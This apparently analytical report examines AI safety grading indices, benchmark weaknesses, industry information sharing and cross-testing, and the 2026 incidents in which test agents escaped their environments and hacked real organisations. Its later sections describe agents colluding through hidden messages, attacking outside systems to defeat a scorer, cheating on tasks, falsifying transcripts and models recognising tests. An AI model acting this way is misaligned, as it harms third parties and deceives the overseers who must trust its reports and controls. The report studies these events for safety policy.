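| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Some of these changes are small. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Meta reached a D+ by the same margin. xAI and DeepSeek fell further, by at least 0.35 and 0.53 points. Part of any change could come from the index itself, which added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

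*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on whether they disclose particular facts, such as the sources of their training data or incidents of misuse. IBM came first with 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

### Whether companies changed

The transparency index has the longer record of the two.

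| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies contacted that agreed to submit a report | not asked | 74% | 30% |

The 2024 edition provides the best evidence that a public score can change what companies do. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used to train their main models. The companies released this information in reports written for the index, so it is hard to attribute the disclosures to anything else. But the researchers had also spent months discussing the scores with company staff, which involves much more than publishing a ranking.

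Much of the gain did not last, although the drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline because the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025, required more useful answers, and added companies that disclose little. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows lower scores for seven of the nine companies assessed in both years, with Meta falling 29 points and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped preparing their own reports.

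The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. If so, publishing scores works best where customers already care about them.

The safety index shows less sign of change. Its first edition, in 2024, gave Anthropic a C and five other companies a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes IEEE Spectrum. The leaders' grades rose by the winter of 2025, but since then one company has improved and four have declined. Five companies answered the winter survey, according to Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Five also answered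 in 2026, though xAI dropped out.

Meta's improvement may be due to legal deadlines rather than published grades. The Future of Life Institute attributes the improvement partly to a more detailed safety framework, and Meta and several other companies updated their frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Every leading developer now receives a grade, so there is no ungraded group for comparison.

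While the Institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also diluted or dropped their pledges to pause if their models came too close to certain dangers. In some cases, they made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Anthropic still kept its C+ and its first place. A ranking puts little pressure on a company to keep a demanding promise when its rivals are abandoning theirs.

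None of this shows whether incidents became rarer, and better disclosure would reveal more of them, as better reporting does in hospitals. The safety index's reviewers noted that strong benchmark results coexisted with serious harm in use, and the Institute calls benchmark performance "a floor". Its new incident indicator relies on publicly reported cases, including some undecided lawsuits. The agent breaches of 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades, but that may partly reflect how widely people use their models and how much the companies disclose.

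### Why a better score may not mean a safer model

A model can improve on a safety test simply by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on safety benchmarks matched their rankings on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and zero would mean no relationship.

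Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences, compared with an average of 67.5% between the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher and advertise the result as progress on safety. Such a score can still be useful, since a more capable model may make fewer accidental mistakes, but the same model could do more damage if someone used it maliciously.

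Scores on newer safety benchmarks often don't closely track a model's general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) between safety and a popular measure of general ability. On AILuminate, Google's small Gemma 2 9b scored "Very Good", higher than the "Good" given to the much more capable GPT-4o.

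A score that is independent of capability may still measure the wrong thing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are safe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines those two figures:

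F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models did worse than this, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Different benchmarks also produced different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a model can do well by refusing or by being too incompetent to finish. Wang and colleagues treat their analysis as exploratory and ran each model only once per benchmark. *DeepSight* (2026) found a similar pattern among 14 models, none of which led on more than two kinds of risk. A buyer can't tell from one overall safety score which risks a model handles well.

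### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the car makers' braking systems, AI models sometimes try to work out whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from Anthropic's models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20% to 80% during its training. These figures count only what a model writes, so they could miss cases in which it recognises a test without mentioning it.

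Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues directly measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest, so the problem is likely to grow.

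A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does behave differently, it could look safer than it is, or more dangerous if it breaks rules because it knows the situation is fake. There is some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how models behaved on safety tasks by altering the internal signals linked to test recognition.

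The wording of a prompt also affects safety scores, though not always as expected. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when it said the situation was real. These averages show that small changes in framing can alter a score by about a third. They do not show which way the score errs, although Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate safety in use.

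### What counts from real use would add

Even a perfect test leaves out how often the danger arises. The number of harmful replies a model gives in a year is

conversations × share with a hazardous prompt × share of those prompts it answers badly.

A safety benchmark measures how often a model gives harmful replies to hazardous prompts, but not how often users send such prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 0.5% of hazardous prompts and has a billion conversations. It would give 5,000 harmful replies if one conversation in 1,000 contained such a prompt, but 50 if one in 100,000 did. The benchmark's prompts may also differ from those of real users. Wan and colleagues found that usage and its effects are among the subjects companies disclose least about.

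The same gap makes raw incident counts misleading. A developer with 30 incidents in 600 million agent tasks has a rate of 5 per 100 million. A developer with 10 incidents in 50 million tasks has a higher rate, 20 per 100 million, despite having fewer incidents.

New York's report cards for heart surgery used actual deaths and operations, so publication doesn't cause this problem. AI developers could publish outcome data or give them to a trusted third party. Either way, the data would need several parts.

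| What to record | What it would fix |
|---|---|
| Incidents and near misses, under one definition and with their severity | Test answers standing in for harm |
| Number of conversations and agent tasks | Popular models looking worse because more people use them |
| Kind of use, and what the agent had permission to do | Unfair comparisons between easy and risky work |
| Model version, and which safeguards were on | Nobody knowing whether good benchmark scores predict fewer incidents |
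| How each incident came to light, with outside checks on a random sample of activity | Poor detection looking like safety |

Such data would also reduce the problem of test recognition, because they would describe what models did when nobody was testing them.

Incident data would arrive too late for some purposes. A developer needs to judge a model before releasing it, when no record of its use exists. Even after release, if a failure happens once in 100 million tasks, it would take about 300 million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. For the worst dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, waiting for incidents would be indefensible, so developers still need tests, even imperfect ones.

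Outcome data would also miss harm that leaves no clear event to count. The Future of Life Institute mentions the gradual loss of people's ability to think for themselves, which no incident log would capture. A model that hid what it had done would also leave a clean record. Outside reviewers could catch some of these cases, but only if developers let them examine users' private conversations.

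## The Frontier Model Forum and cross-testing between rivals

No group of AI developers is publicly known to pool outcome data of this kind, but six developers share other safety information privately. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement lets them warn one another about attacks on their models and dangerous things the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models.

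The six are not fully independent rivals. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic. Microsoft therefore has a financial reason to want both companies to avoid a disaster.

### What the six members share

The Frontier Model Forum began by passing on warnings that its members had already published. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Forum alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on threats. Members' experts and lawyers then spent a year deciding what else the firms could share. They focused narrowly on large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

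| Category | Examples | What a firm risks by sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks; training data that an attacker has tampered with | Admitting that its safeguards failed, though rivals' models may have the same flaw |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods | Little, because the information is mostly about outsiders |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make weapons, attack computers or act on its own | Showing rivals how far its research has advanced |

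The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security: detecting threats, preparing for incidents, designing safety tests, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems, doing safety research, writing internal safety rules, and training models to close known safety gaps.

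These limits resemble the Michigan surgeons' ban on commercial use, but they are harder to enforce. A developer that learns how well a rival's model can hack also learns how fast the rival is progressing, and can't easily forget this when planning its next model.

### What the Forum says has improved

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security weaknesses, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on *dual-use prompts*, questions about subjects such as biology or hacking that could serve either legitimate work or an attack. It says its legal and technical systems keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust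 law, but it gives few details of how they work.

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum went further, writing that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not identify any of them. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications on the scheme between March 2025 and May 2026. None gives the number of items shared, how many of the six firms contributed, how many weaknesses the firms fixed, or whether successful attacks became rarer. One firm could be supplying nearly all the items, as one platform did in the federal government's automated threat-sharing system.

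The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, has defended putting the usefulness of information before its volume, which is a reasonable priority. He told a congressional subcommittee that important signals can get lost in a growing mass of technical information (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Forum could publish better numbers without revealing how any attack works. Suppose members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, 25 also worked on another member's model, and only five of those still worked a month later. Recipients would have blocked 20 attacks, but they would have blocked some of them without sharing. To check whether sharing made a difference, outsiders could test newly public jailbreaks on members' models and on those of non-members such as xAI. If members' advantage in resisting them had grown since March 2025, that would be some evidence that sharing helped,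 though members may also have increased their safety spending faster.

A newer project could make such counts easier to compare. In November 2026 the Forum released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Each jailbreak gets from zero to three points on each of four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker could already do?
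- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The points combine into a rating from low to critical, and the first question counts most. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

Many developers already have their own rating systems, so a common scale would address one obstacle to pooling. But the first question compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. The same jailbreak could therefore score lower in 2028 than in 2026 because attackers had better alternatives. As with AILuminate's relative grades, lower ratings would not necessarily mean models had become safer.

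### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between information sharing and incident reporting. Sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prevent future harm, as when a developer tells its rivals about a new jailbreak. Reporting means notifying a government authority after an event that meets set criteria, such as a model causing serious harm, and is generally required by law.

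The Forum wants to keep information sharing between firms separate from mandatory reporting, because firms would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that short reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if firms are expected to have found the root cause by then. A regulator could avoid that problem by asking for a brief notice first and a full analysis later.

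American hospital law shows how sharing could be kept separate from mandatory reporting, since it protects confidential analyses but not the reports that a state requires. Under an equivalent rule for AI, sharing an incident would neither create nor remove a duty to report it. The Forum argues that sharing should not create such a duty. Ensuring that it doesn't remove one matters just as much to the public, because otherwise a developer could tell its rivals about a serious incident and keep it from the government.

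### How close this comes to a collaborative

The Forum covers some of a collaborative's six steps.

| Step | What the Forum does |
|---|---|
| Detect | Members decide what to share; the common scale for jailbreaks is still a draft |
| Pool | Members exchange information through the Forum |
| Find a common cause | Members could compare cases, but the Forum has given no example |
| Agree a change | The Forum writes guidance, including on dual-use prompts |
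| Carry it out | Left to each firm, as far as is publicly known |
| Measure again | No published results |

The biggest difference is that the Forum's members mainly share warnings about how a model could fail or cause harm, whereas hospitals count how often patients are harmed. A developer whose agent exceeded its permitted bounds could probably report this under "vulnerabilities" or "capabilities of concern", but the agreement is voluntary. The Forum has not described any duty to report or any penalty for free-riding, such as Keystone's threat of exclusion.

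The Forum is therefore closer to cybersecurity's sharing centres (ISACs), though its guidance and test data go beyond what those centres offer. Meserole says the agreement complements them, and wants policymakers to build on existing channels instead of creating new ones. He has an obvious interest in that advice, but also a good argument for it, since people who already trust one another can start exchanging information sooner.

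The Forum has a policy against lobbying, so it avoids one problem that the oil spill commission saw in the American Petroleum Institute. It still depends on the industry for support, and most of what outsiders know about its results comes from the Forum itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a separate standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027.

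The Forum also does not include every frontier developer. In February 2026 it said it intended to try sharing with others, and in May it was still working on this. Meanwhile, an attack that works on many companies' models could keep working on those of developers that were never warned.

### Sharing evidence of copying

In April 2026 it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to stop competitors, especially in China, from copying their models through *distillation*. This means training a new model on an existing model's answers, often much more cheaply than building one from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the three firms' terms of service forbid unauthorised copying. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that they shared information to detect and block attempts and identify who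 was responsible. Most of the account comes from unnamed people, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part.

Developers have both safety and financial reasons for this kind of sharing. Meserole argues that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a copy that anyone can download could help criminals. Copies also threaten the original developers' sales. According to one anonymous source, US officials estimated that copying cost developers billions of dollars in profit a year. However, the companies had not shown how much Chinese developers depended on it.

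A firm gains when its rivals are harder to copy. If a company distils Claude and sells the result cheaply, both Anthropic and OpenAI may lose customers. In the earlier example of two rivals, reading the other's report added 5 to a firm's payoff and filing its own subtracted 2. Suppose that sharing evidence of copying instead adds 1, because the rival becomes better protected. If the rival also shares, the firm gets 6 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If the rival withholds, the firm gets 1 by sharing and 0 by withholding. The firm should therefore share whether or not its rival does, even in an open pool.

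A developer gets no such benefit from disclosing an incident that its own agent caused. Developers will therefore probably be more willing to share information about outsiders who threaten them all than about their own mistakes, which is the information an incident pool needs most.

The copying case is only one example, and even there the sharing was limited. According to the Hindustan Times, the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to exchange, although the Forum had said two months earlier that its systems ensured compliance. In June, Meserole asked for clearer guidance, particularly on distillation.

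### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, hoping to find problems that the developer's own tests had missed. Both published their results in August. OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

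*OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic's tests included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, trying to avoid being shut down and helping people misuse the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

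The models differed most clearly in how they handled questions they could not answer reliably. The Claude models declined up to 70% of these questions, according to AI News' *openai and anthropic share models for joint ai safety testing*. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but made up more facts. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba suggested that the best approach was probably somewhere in between.

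Neither approach is always safer. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 hard questions, getting 20 right and 10 wrong, while a bolder one answers 95, getting 50 right and 45 wrong. A doctor checking a drug dose might want the first model because it makes far fewer errors, while someone looking for research ideas might prefer the second because it gives more correct answers.

The tests also found different weaknesses in each company's models, so each company had something to learn. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, and OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. But the tests didn't measure harm in use, so they can't show whether either company's models later became safer.

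Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. OpenAI's Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini wanted the companies to do such testing more regularly.

### The proposed binding agreement

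On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had negotiated a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. Each company would use the other's commercial models through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model. The agreement excluded unreleased models, and neither company would keep the other's data from the tests.

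The ban on keeping data addresses the fear of copying, since a tester's questions produce the raw material for distillation, as Ehsan points out. But it could also make the tests less useful. If "data" includes the model's answers, the tester could not compare them with a later version's answers or collect failures to look for a common cause.

Leaving out unreleased models is a more serious limitation. The OpenAI model that hacked other companies' systems in July 2026 was unreleased, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, so the proposed tests would not have covered it. The agreement would have given a rival roughly the access a customer has, whereas nuclear operators let their peers spend two weeks inspecting inside a plant.

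Press accounts disagree about whether the companies signed a cross-testing agreement. Mint describes the negotiations as continuing, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) notes that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. SBS places the talks early in the year, and a source familiar with them did not know whether the companies had reached a final deal before the July hacking. Ehsan quotes a podcast's claim that they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This is weak evidence because the podcast was summarising other reporting. Both companies declined to comment, and neither has confirmed signing an agreement.

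Liability may be one obstacle to cross-testing. Elon Musk, who has proposed that rivals test each other's models before release, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it ignored a competitor's warning. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because taking part creates a written record of known risks that a company can avoid by staying out. A rule requiring every frontier developer to take part would remove the advantage of staying out. Legal privilege could also remove the liability risk, but it would weaken the pressure to fix what the tests found.

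Since then, both companies have given outside evaluators much deeper access than the proposed agreement would have given a rival. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, evaluators can see source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its analysis, but it can have certain confidential details removed.

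These evaluators do not sell a competing model, so developers have less reason to fear being copied. METR will also see problems at both companies and could notice a pattern that neither would find alone. Its confidentiality terms will determine whether it can warn one company about a failure it saw at the other.

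## The 2026 agent breaches: how lessons passed between developers

In July 2026, one AI developer learned from a rival's incident within days, without a pool of incident data or a shared evaluator. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. By the next day, it had found three break-ins it hadn't known about.

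Meta and Google had cases too. Most of the breaches happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run with some safeguards switched off to see what a model can do. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In several of these cases, the model broke into a real company instead.

### When the breaches happened and when they became public

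OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts, and Anthropic's appears in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Most of the public information about the Meta and Google breaches comes from the press, including Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular, which appears in four rows of the table, is an Israeli start-up that tests models for all four developers.

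| Developer and what its agents reached | Event | Developer found out | Public found out | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations, in tests with Irregular | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies, in tests with Irregular | May | By late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, a public software library | May | Unclear | By mid-September | OpenAI |
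| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: outside systems, in tests by Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Early August | OpenAI and the Institute |
| Meta: one company, in a test with Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | By 6 August | Meta or The Information |

The delays had different causes. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. The next table assumes that Google first learned of its cases from that notification.

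| | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic (earliest case) | 12 to 16 weeks | 6 days |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks | About 7 weeks |

A duty to share would shorten only the delay between discovering a breach and disclosing it. Anthropic told the public within a week, but it had taken at least 12 weeks to notice the first break-in. Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything.

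OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were behind the attack, even after Hugging Face had announced it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data were safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their hacking tests, but they saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files their agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

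OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the case by comparing records, which is the purpose of pooling incident data. But OpenAI needed records from the victim, Hugging Face, rather than from a rival, and a pool limited to frontier developers would have excluded Hugging Face.

### How the warning spread

Anthropic says it started its search because of OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six, about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

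Anthropic reported its findings to Irregular on 27 July, and says neither company knew about the underlying problem before the search. Irregular's warnings to other developers in late July therefore probably passed on those findings. The contractor acted partly as a trusted third party, since it could warn competitors without their having to share information with one another.

There is less evidence that OpenAI's announcement prompted other developers to search. Neither Meta nor Google is known to have begun a review because of it, and they may have waited to hear from Irregular. All four developers could also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the warnings that outsiders can trace came from a public announcement and a contractor.

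The developers had the same basic failure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that models unintentionally had internet access and that some took offensive action against real systems. In one of Anthropic's cases, and in Meta's and Google's, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports this detail for Meta and says Irregular is writing new standards for safe testing.

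A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Anthropic likewise blames a misunderstanding. Each developer could see only its own part of the problem, so one that found a case might have treated it as a one-off mistake. Irregular could more easily see that the problem affected all its customers.

The models reacted differently when they encountered signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7, the oldest Anthropic model involved, carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, while a newer research model stopped. Google says its model also stopped each time. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but four developers whose models had faced similar exercises could learn more by comparing results. For example, they could check whether the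 models that stopped had received training that the others lacked.

Google said the least in public. According to Engadget, it told the Wall Street Journal that the hacks did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had noted in August that Irregular listed Google as a customer, so outsiders had reason to suspect a Google case weeks before the Journal reported one.

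Google's silence probably did little to delay the main repair, because Irregular already knew about the fault and says it fixed the problem weeks before Google's cases became public. But the silence kept other developers from learning how Google's model had behaved. Public disclosure gives each company a reason to present its case favourably. Anthropic listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and Google said its incidents were not cases of misalignment. A common body that applied one severity scale would make those claims easier to compare.

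### What the August reviews found

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR published a 91-page analysis with Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three outside researchers had spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

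OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, would have recorded all of this only as a count of solved tasks. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible, which appears to have pushed agents towards cheating. A score can't show that, and successful cheating would have raised it.

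OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions, but the outside researchers at METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. They put a great deal of effort into defeating this check, which, as far as METR could tell, did not exist.

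The difference matters to other developers that run such tests, because guarding the solutions more carefully would address the cause OpenAI gave but wouldn't stop agents from attacking outside systems for clues about the scorer.

OpenAI has since built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise computers outside its task. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, these attempts could become more than 100 times less frequent when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Other developers could build a similar test. Incident data can therefore improve benchmarks by revealing what testers had failed to measure.

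The outside review was narrow. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions and on a period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine:

- how the behaviour had developed during training;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes worked.

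Other developers would want answers to most of these before changing their own practice. OpenAI's report gives some answers, including that cheating became more common during the training of the main model involved. But the researchers did not verify that report or see it before publication, and they couldn't run the main model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had called in July for investigators to have that ability and access to training data, and had said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

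Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. An AI incident pool would have to guard against falsified records and dishonest analysis by the models involved, a problem that aviation investigators don't have with flight recorders.

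### What the law required

According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach but did not have to report it under California's SB 53, because state officials said it fell below the reporting threshold. The EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

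Google also notified authorities about its incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, but the public learned of them from a newspaper.

GovAI makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column gives an event from 2026 that bears on each.

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack |
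| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | All four developers had breaches during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI invited them |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face could not at first identify its attacker |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Many transcripts had gaps, and agents had falsified parts of some |
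| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | METR worried that its findings might discourage companies from inviting investigators again |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of METR's review |

The last recommendation comes closest to a collaborative, because it continues after the report. The first recommendation conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's view that near-miss reporting should stay voluntary. The events of 2026 offer some support to both sides. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic disclosed its three cases within a week of finding them, so a legal duty was apparently unnecessary in those cases. But Google judged that its own cases didn't need disclosing, and a voluntary system leaves that judgement to the company with the most to lose from disclosure.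 GovAI's proposed safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early from penalties, is a reasonable response to the Forum's fear that a broad duty would discourage candour.

None of the seven recommendations would require developers to search old records after a serious incident elsewhere, although such a search uncovered Anthropic's three cases.

### What earlier warnings could have prevented

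The attack on Hugging Face, Google's three break-ins and Anthropic's earliest case all happened before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so sharing that began with the announcement could only prevent later breaches.

However, OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several and failed to act. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some could have led to an earlier response.

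| Date | Time before the attack began | What OpenAI's staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 6 weeks | An agent was exchanging messages with others, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | 2 weeks | Unusual network activity came from a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
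| 5 July | 6 days | Agents had taken control of software inside the test environment | OpenAI shut down the compromised software, added restrictions, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

OpenAI could have acted on these signs without pooled incident data, much as BP already had the lessons of its Grangemouth accidents. Sharing the technical details might not have helped, because the agents used a different and previously unknown flaw in July. Other developers could have helped only by challenging OpenAI's decisions, such as by asking why the test was still running after 27 June. Nuclear operators let their peers challenge them in this way, but no AI developer has yet let a rival do so.

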